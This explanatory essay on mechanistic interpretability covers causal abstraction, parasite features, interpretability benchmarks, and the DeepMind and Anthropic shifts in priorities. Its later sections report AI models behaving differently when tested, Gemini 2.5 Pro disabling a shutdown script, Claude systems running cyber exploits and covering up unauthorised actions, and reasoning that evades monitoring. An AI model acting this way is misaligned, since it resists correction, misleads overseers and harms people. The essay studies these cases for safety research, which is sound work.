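In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons might have held information about the city, or they might have supplied a constant that the model needed for any answer. These explanations conflict, but both predict this result. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and almost nothing changed, which is strong evidence against the idea that they held information about the city.

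*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and published incompatible accounts of the mechanism in what appeared to be the same model. Each explanation had seemed valid on its own.

### When the map does the computing

The readings of X and Y used simple cut-offs to translate activations into "true" and "false". A more complicated translation can make almost any explanation fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

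- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite pieces of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network always gets the task right.

The adding network from earlier shows how the proof works. The base is again (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and the hypothesis is that the network adds a and b first. Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complex map can identify the source, compute 4 + 5 = 9, and put 9 in the coordinate reserved for a + b. It can identify the base in the same way and record c = 3 in the other coordinates.

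After the swap, the coordinates hold 9 and 3 along with the other information about the base. If no ordinary input produces this combination, nothing in the network's normal behaviour limits how the map translates it back into activations. The map can therefore send it to activations that make the network output 12. The hypothesis then passes, even though the map has done both additions. With a different map, the hypothesis that the network adds b and c first could pass in the same way.

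Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily a computer could learn such maps. Their language task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm checks which name appears twice and chooses the other. They looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a small neural network as the map.

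The score was 100% for untrained models with random weights, at every model size. In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the untrained models and early checkpoints could not, so the ability must have come from the map.

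Philosophers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Geiger and colleagues recount in their paper on computational explanation that, on early theories, a physical system runs a program if some mapping connects their states. Many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's. The theorem shows that even a causal requirement excludes very little if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

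### Should researchers allow only linear maps?

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which cannot store a table of answers. Linear maps are also preferable because attention heads and MLPs first multiply their input from the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction. If a model stores a variable along a direction, a linear map is the right tool for finding it.

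In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the largest model was fully trained. Their scores rose roughly with the model's ability, as we would hope for a method that reads the network. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves. Models also do not store everything along straight lines; Claude's character counts, for example, lie along helical curves.

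Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

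Suppose, with invented numbers, that the idle neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the position along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is at (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" is at (3, −1). A linear map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. Copying that variable from the woman's sentence to the man's moves the activations for the man's sentence by 3 in each direction, to (0, 2). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, even though the only neuron that registers gender isn't connected to anything.

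A simple control would expose the false explanation in this example. Copying between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the model still writes "is" where the false rule requires "are". This control doesn't help if the model's answers without any copying already match the false explanation's predictions. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in two real tasks, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. A better check is to change each of the combined directions separately. In the example, changing the idle neuron alone would do nothing. However, the researchers concede that it is hard to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently, so people may still disagree about which features are parasites.

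### Does testing on new inputs help?

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn one that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored poorly.

This is good evidence that the map had relied on the particular names. The 100% scores also came from sentences outside the training set, but those sentences reused names from it. A useful test therefore has to exclude whatever the map could have memorised, which may not be obvious.

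New inputs help less with the other problems. There are no new inputs on which to test the XOR network. A parasite feature might work well on new sentences too, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" in some sentences will probably do so in others. In those cases, researchers need a new kind of intervention.

### Should the simplest explanation win?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this property if no small change to it would raise the value of

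log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term measures how well E predicts the data, and k(E) measures how complicated E is. A patch that makes E fit one awkward result has to improve E's predictions by more than it increases E's complexity.

This works well against maps that do the computing, if the map counts as part of the explanation. The algorithm for choosing between "Juana" and "Kristi" is short. But the claim that a random network implements it also needs an eight-layer neural network as the map, which makes the whole explanation very long.

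The complexity of an explanation is harder to measure exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of things the explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and the choice of vocabulary also matters. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one gate, the plain formula for XOR needs four gates and the negated formula needs five. If "not both" and "neither" also count as single gates, each formula needs three.

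Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by its simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. A simple explanation can also be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by the textbook method. Gradient descent does not select methods for being easy for people to describe. Simplicity is therefore most useful for choosing between explanations that have already passed the same intervention tests.

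Unification may be a better guide. An explanation is more unified if it uses the same parts to account for many observations. Induction heads, for example, help models with many different tasks. A contrived map has to be rebuilt for every task, so explanations that rely on one will tend to be less unified. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and rarely ask how circuits for related tasks fit together.

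They see most promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes a huge amount of computation. A good explanation of the weights allows a much shorter proof, and the value it guarantees is only slightly below the exact one. The method therefore tests an explanation's simplicity and accuracy together. A map that did the computing itself should not help, because the proof has to be about the network. As of 2025, nobody knew how to get useful results from this method on large models.

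### Treating equivalent explanations as one

If many explanations differ only in notation, researchers could count them as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The plain and negated readings of the XOR network are equivalent by this definition.

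Their method, Congruity, checks whether two networks share an interpretation without anyone having to say what it is:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Measure how similar the networks' activations are, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If p is that fraction, the score is 1 − |2p − 1|.

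If the two networks work the same way, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 small transformers that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had designed each network to use one of six known procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so the method detected differences that their answers would hardly have shown.

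In a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

However, it does not show which explanation of a network is right. Two networks could score near 1 while researchers still disagreed about what both were doing. The method also requires knowing which components don't matter, and for the language models that information came from circuits other researchers had found. If several circuits are valid, the variants will depend on which one researchers choose.

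### Can researchers live with several explanations?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that every network has a single "ur-explanation", made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. By the paper's standard, an explanation is faithful if its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This rightly rejects explanations that only predict the network's outputs. But activations are lists of numbers, so comparing them with an explanation's steps requires a translation, and the conflicts above are mostly about which translation to use.

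The alternative is to keep any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network well enough for some purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Whether incompatible explanations are acceptable depends on which predictions they share. The plain and reversed readings of the XOR network agree on every ordinary input but disagree after a single swap. Either reading is enough to predict the network's answers, but editing the network requires the right one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, under the most general form of causal abstraction, agreement between two models on the effects of every corresponding intervention does not necessarily establish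 where the network represents each variable.

An engineer who wants a model to forget something dangerous often cares most about where that knowledge is stored. Suppose two explanations place it in different groups of neurons. The engineer can remove each group separately and then both together. If removing one group erases the knowledge and removing the other has no effect, only one explanation was right. If the knowledge survives until both groups are gone, each explanation covered only one of two copies, and an engineer who relied on either would have left the model able to use the other copy.

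## How do interpretation methods perform when the right answer is known?

When two methods give conflicting accounts of a language model, researchers have no known answer to check them against. They can instead test the methods on a system whose workings they already know, or on one that contains nothing to find.

### What neuroscience missed in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether common neuroscience methods would lead anyone to the engineers' description of a chip, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand it at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The adder consists of logic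 gates, and the gates consist of transistors. A simulation reproduces all 3,510 transistors well enough to run games, so Jonas and Kording could record the activity of any transistor or remove it.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip whose workings were already known. One experiment removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors only help to perform simple operations such as addition, which the games use differently, so a researcher who concluded from this experiment that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong.

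Other analyses were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, correctly linked the instruction decoder to the registers, but it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

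The poor results were partly due to the choice of behaviour. The chip only started games, which involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording say they could have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Most of the methods also only observed the chip. Removing a transistor is an intervention, much like ablating an attention head, but either one can show that a behaviour needs a component without showing what the component does.

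### Networks built to run a known program

A microprocessor is not a neural network, so interpretability researchers have made transformers with known contents. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One of their programs reports, at each letter, what share of the letters so far are "x":

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
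| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the compiled network, an MLP fills in the middle row by looking up each letter, and an attention head fills in the bottom row by averaging the middle row up to the current position. The residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold one variable each. Anyone testing an interpretation method on this network can check the method's answer against the program.

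The disadvantage is that compiled networks are unnaturally tidy. Most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction, so a method might succeed on them and fail on a network that learned from data. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used gradient descent to train transformers to follow a chosen circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to a part of the network and trained the network to do three things:

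- give the right answer on ordinary inputs
- give the same output as the circuit when the same swap of activations is made in both
- keep its output unchanged when a swap involves a part of the network outside the circuit.

The last requirement was new and proved necessary. Without it, parts outside the circuit still affected the output, even in networks that passed every swap of the assigned parts. An explanation can therefore have perfect interchange intervention accuracy and still leave out some of the computation.

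InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. All but one run small programs, and the exception completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which uses interventions to determine which connections belong to the circuit, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons had not shown which was better. Edge attribution patching, a much faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, did poorly. A version that uses integrated gradients, which are averaged over several steps between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

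The planting procedure may have caused some of these differences. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they trained the networks until they passed every test. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have in other networks. The planted circuits also may not be fully isolated, since parts outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them.

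### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark for interpretation methods, mostly on ordinary language models. One half of it concerns circuits. To score a circuit C, they keep its connections intact and patch everything outside it with activations from an input that has a different right answer. If m is the model's margin in favour of the original answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched, the circuit's faithfulness is

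f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 4 and the fully patched model favours the other answer by 4. A circuit that favours the right answer by a margin of 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit with a margin of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25, because it leaves out parts that reduced the full model's margin.

Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the parts that help the model succeed should prefer 1.25, while someone who wants to explain what the model does should prefer 1. The benchmark therefore uses two measures, both of which cover circuits C_k containing every proportion k of the model's connections, from none to all:

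CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk (higher is better)

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk (0 is best)

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs performed best on average across the tasks. With good methods, CMD for Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.01 on the sentences about Mary and John, but no lower than 0.18 on the harder set of school science questions.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known circuit for the Mary and John task. Because they knew the circuit, they could calculate AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random connection outside it.

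| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, replacing activations with averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The two columns rank the methods very differently. Patching each connection separately gave the best circuit in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. The comparison is limited because the columns describe two different networks and only one circuit is known, but it is a reason not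 to assume that a circuit is the true one because it reproduces the model's behaviour.

The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a given variable. For the prompt "Paris is on the continent of", a good method should swap the continent without changing what the model would say about the country or language. The answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the rest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) adds results from a later competition. The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

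| What the researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Selected individual numbers in the activation | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| DAS with a non-linear step in training | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |

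DAS had an advantage because it is the only one of the original methods that uses the variable to build its directions. The comparison between autoencoder features and individual numbers is fairer, because the researchers used the same procedure to select from each, and the features did no better than the numbers. This counts against using autoencoders to locate a variable that someone has already thought of, but the comparison didn't test whether they can suggest new ones.

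The last column illustrates a limit of the benchmark. Except on the model with the planted circuit, it scores methods against plausible hypotheses rather than known answers. To test for a carried 1, for instance, researchers might run the model on 17 + 25, which requires carrying, and insert the supposed carry variable from 30 + 47, which does not. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. In the tests for this variable, the model behaved as predicted only 35% to 54% of the time, depending on the method. The methods may have failed to find the variable, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the model may not have one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining a rough estimate with the last digit.

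The competition also improved the circuit scores. One team averaged the results of several methods, and another recalculated each connection's score on resampled data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Neither approach scored best on both measures. Arad and colleagues say that the gains from non-linear methods need more checking because a flexible enough method can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, which is consistent with the theorem about non-linear maps.

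### Can a score recognise a false explanation?

All these comparisons rely on scores, which may be faulty. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty such scores on ten simulated systems. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation, a map between the levels, and some deliberately broken versions. One system was a gas of simulated particles, much like Marr's example, with the gas laws as its explanation. Another was a transformer compiled with Tracr, and a third was the MOS 6502.

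Scores that only compare predictions on ordinary inputs were unreliable, because a false explanation can predict the outputs on those inputs perfectly. Scores based on causal abstraction did best, but not all of them were good enough. In six experiments, each designed to isolate one kind of failure, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the false explanations. It compares final outputs, so it can miss errors in how an explanation describes the steps in between. It also doesn't intervene on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

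Méloux and colleagues propose a score they call causal abstraction error. In the notation used earlier, with L for the system, H for the explanation and τ for the map between them, it is the average of

D( τ(L[I ← i](x)), H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x)) )

where D measures how far apart the two results are. The interventions can change several variables at once, and some add noise to parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the noise changes the result, the explanation has left out something that matters. This score detected all six failures, usually within about 30 interventions. Without the noise, it missed two of them.

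Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one test, the compiled transformer ranked the numbers in a list, and the false explanation was wrong only when the smallest number came first. This happens in one of every ℓ random lists of length ℓ on average, and the number of interventions needed to find the error grew in proportion to ℓ. An explanation that fails on 1% of interventions has a 37% chance of passing 100 of them without an error (0.99 to the power of 100).

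The same researchers designed the score and the failures, including the ones that only a test of the omitted parts could detect. A benchmark built by other people would be a fairer test, and the researchers themselves suggest blind evaluations. They also supplied the correct map for each system, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. Their results for the 6502 are still encouraging compared with those of Jonas and Kording, who found that neuroscience methods failed to discover how the chip works. Someone who already has the right description of the chip can verify it.

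### Tests with nothing to find

Another kind of test uses transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on these transformers produce features that score about as well as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random transformer still gives every token its own embedding and carries it along the residual stream. A feature could therefore respond to "Tuesday" wherever it appears, and the label "Tuesday" would accurately describe the input without describing anything the network had learned.

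The result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless, only that a good interpretability score is not evidence of learning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null hypothesis, a specific account of what they would see if there were nothing to find. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found active regions. Such an analysis tests thousands of locations, and if each has a 0.1% chance of looking active by accident, about 10 out of 10,000 will.

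Suppose a method gives a circuit in a trained model a score of 0.9. A researcher could run the whole method again, including the search, on 99 networks with random weights. If 20 of them also reach 0.9, the score is unremarkable. If none do, the trained model has the highest of 100 scores, which would have only a 1% chance of happening if it were no different from the random networks. The search is repeated on each random network because it would be unfair to compare the best of many circuits from the trained model with a single arbitrary circuit from a random one.

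The right null hypothesis depends on the claim. A model with random weights is a suitable comparison for testing whether training produced a structure. If the claim is that certain attention heads produce a behaviour, it is better to compare them with the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same model.

### Swaps that activate an idle pathway

An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. The parasite features described earlier relied on a direction the model already used for something else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that an intervention can also create an effect through a direction the model normally doesn't use.

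Suppose a model says whether a landmark is in Paris or Rome, and a researcher studies a location with two numbers. The first is −1 for Paris and 1 for Rome, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every ordinary prompt. A later layer would respond to it if it ever changed. The real work happens elsewhere in the model, which contributes −3 for Paris and 3 for Rome to a final score:

score = (−3 or 3) + 10 × (second number)

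The model answers "Rome" if the score is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. The researcher replaces the activations from a prompt about Paris, (−1, 0), with those from a prompt about Rome, (1, 0).

| What the researcher copies | Activation afterwards | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −3 | Paris |
| The first number | (1, 0) | −3 | Paris |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | −3 | Paris |
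| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −3 | Paris |
| The position along the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 7 | Rome |

The diagonal mixes the two numbers. Moving along it far enough to match the Rome prompt adds 1 to each of them, so the second number becomes 1, a value it never has on an ordinary prompt. The swap also works in reverse and for any pair of landmarks, so the diagonal has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. DAS could easily select the diagonal.

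The table suggests some checks. One warning sign is that copying part of the activation changed the answer, although copying all of it did not. The researcher can also check whether the swap produced values outside the usual range. The most important check is whether the part of the direction that later layers read varies with the city on ordinary prompts, which it does not here. Many useful directions also include something later layers ignore, so finding that alone doesn't discredit this one.

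### How many tests are enough?

The false direction passes every swap, so running more prompts would not expose it. Using too few prompts, however, makes measured success rates imprecise. MIB's test set for simple multiple-choice questions has 50 items, so the formula given earlier for a fixed number of tests puts the margin on a success rate at about 0.19 in either direction. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, though comparing the methods on the same items helps.

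Searching through many components also produces false discoveries. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If a researcher tested each at the 5% level for an effect on some behaviour, and none had one, about seven would still seem to. Asiaee recommends dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates (here 0.05/144, or about 0.0003 for each head). A researcher who thinks of a hypothesis only after seeing some results can test it fairly on fresh data. MIB keeps a private test set for this purpose. For the Mary and John task, this set contains names that don't appear in the public test data.

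For researchers who decide when to stop as the results come in, Asiaee's simplest method spreads the permitted error δ over every possible stopping point. After n tests, the margin is

√(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)), where δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δ_n add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the true average stays within the margin of the observed average at every stage. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a researcher who had fixed the number of tests in advance.

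A second method gives narrower margins when results vary little. It imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that a procedure's true success rate is higher than some value m. After each test, with a result B between 0 and 1 and a stake λ, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(B − m)

If the true rate is m, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so a researcher can reject m if that happens. With m = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough to reject m. Asiaee's full method adjusts the stakes as results arrive.

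He applied both methods to circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. Patching a 13-head circuit into a run on an altered prompt restored an average of 97% of the model's normal preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the average was at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,875. A circuit of only three heads restored an average of 96%, and the betting method needed 110 tests to establish that this average was above 90%. Both averages are reliably high, but these tests don't show which circuit is the better explanation.

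Asiaee's method also lets researchers look for failures on purpose. If one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the intended tests but a researcher chooses it 10% of the time, each of its results counts for a tenth as much, so the average still describes the intended mix. In his experiments, this worked better for finding failures than for quickly confirming high scores.

### Does success on small networks carry over?

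Gupta and colleagues see InterpBench as a minimum requirement, since a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a leading model. This is mostly fair, but a method can also fail because of how researchers planted the circuit, as the very small gradients in their networks show.

Success on these networks is harder to extrapolate to language models. Each network runs one algorithm, while a language model has many that share the same residual stream. The planted steps occupy whole attention heads or MLPs, but a trained model may spread a step across many components. The researchers also know which task to study and what kind of answer to expect. When they ran ACDC, the planted networks behaved more like ordinarily trained networks than the compiled ones did, but all of these networks were small and did the same simple tasks.

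Rankings of methods don't always carry over from one network to another, even when both are small. ACDC, which relies on interventions, was among the best methods on InterpBench's 16 networks, while patching each connection separately did worse than chance on MIB's planted circuit. The methods and the numbers of examples differed, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

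Researchers could narrow the gap by planting algorithms in larger models that also do many other things. The test in which auditors used natural language autoencoders to find a hidden motive was a step in this direction, since it used a full-sized Claude model. But a planted motive may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. In a stricter test, investigators would examine several models, only some of which had a planted algorithm, without being told which. The rate of false discoveries in the untouched models would matter as much as the rate of correct ones in the others. If both rates held steady as the models grew and the planted algorithm became a smaller part of what they did, researchers would have good reason to trust the method's findings of the same kind in a leading model.

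## Which level should researchers aim for?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. Some want the full mechanism, a description of the model's parts and connections that would account for everything it does. Others would accept partial, higher-level descriptions if they answer questions that matter now. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to work mainly towards the full mechanism. DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's did a year later.

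### DeepMind's case for starting with a problem

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, say that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, including their own, have made disappointing progress. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove a component, other parts of the network may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models also now work over many steps, with random sampling and calls to outside tools, so the computation to be explained extends far beyond one pass through the network. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". The 2025 post is milder. It calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and argues that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

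The approach it recommends has four parts:

1. Choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them.
2. Find a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, it could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering. Develop something more complicated only if these fail.
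4. Keep checking that success on the proxy task still means progress towards the goal.

The main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

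This was enough to show that nobody should take the 0% at face value. The 8% is harder to interpret, because steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this a core difficulty and report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. The measured rate therefore depends on the choice of vector and is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

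In a second case, the simplest method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that the machine would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused rather than trying to preserve itself, since it could not both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had planned to examine the model's internals only if simpler methods failed, so they stopped there.

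### What sparse autoencoders failed to do

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this as a mistake. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller reconstruction error would allow researchers to do.

The team learned more when it tried practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning (removing something a model has learned). Other groups have had similar results. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, autoencoder features were slightly worse than raw activation numbers for locating a city's continent (64% against 68%), and in Karvonen and colleagues'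 test they did not improve predictions of behaviour.

Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody was looking for. They helped uncover a model's hidden goal and revealed features that respond to a name only if the model knows facts about that person or thing. The team concluded that researchers who already know what to look for should collect examples of it and train a probe. It moved most of its effort away from autoencoders because they were not useful enough to justify so much of the field's time.

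These results are evidence against a particular tool, but they don't settle which level researchers should aim for. A method can be worse than a probe at detecting harmful requests and still be the only one that shows how a model chooses a rhyme.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

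Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers will need to monitor activations directly.

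Another reason is that some AI behaviour already needs explaining. Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context affected the decision. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape later models, so it continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

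Lindsey's first reason complicates DeepMind's advice. Reading the model's written reasoning solved the shutdown case with little effort, but it would have revealed less about a model that did more of its reasoning silently. Researchers can still start by reading the written reasoning, as long as they do not treat finding no suspicious sentence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Do task scores crowd out understanding?

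The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the new approach judges research by two standards, understanding and improvement on a chosen result, and that a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Methods that study a model's internals take extra work, yet they have to compete with simpler methods that ignore the internals. Researchers keep pursuing whatever wins this competition, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Over time, the essay argues, people come to recognise only "the metric moved" as progress.

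Its main example is the natural language autoencoder, which it predicts will do badly on both. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and a description may mention thoughts the model never had.

The danger is real, but the example partly supports the other side. The clearest evidence that these tools explain less than they seem to is itself a task score, from a test in which they did not improve predictions of behaviour. A score can measure understanding if the task requires understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe one such task, in which researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and other researchers, who were not told the goal, tried to discover it.

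Another example concerns what a model learns when developers train it to reason. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". When given the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at backtracking to correct itself. This suggested that it could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test this, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, and this score is also good evidence for their explanation.

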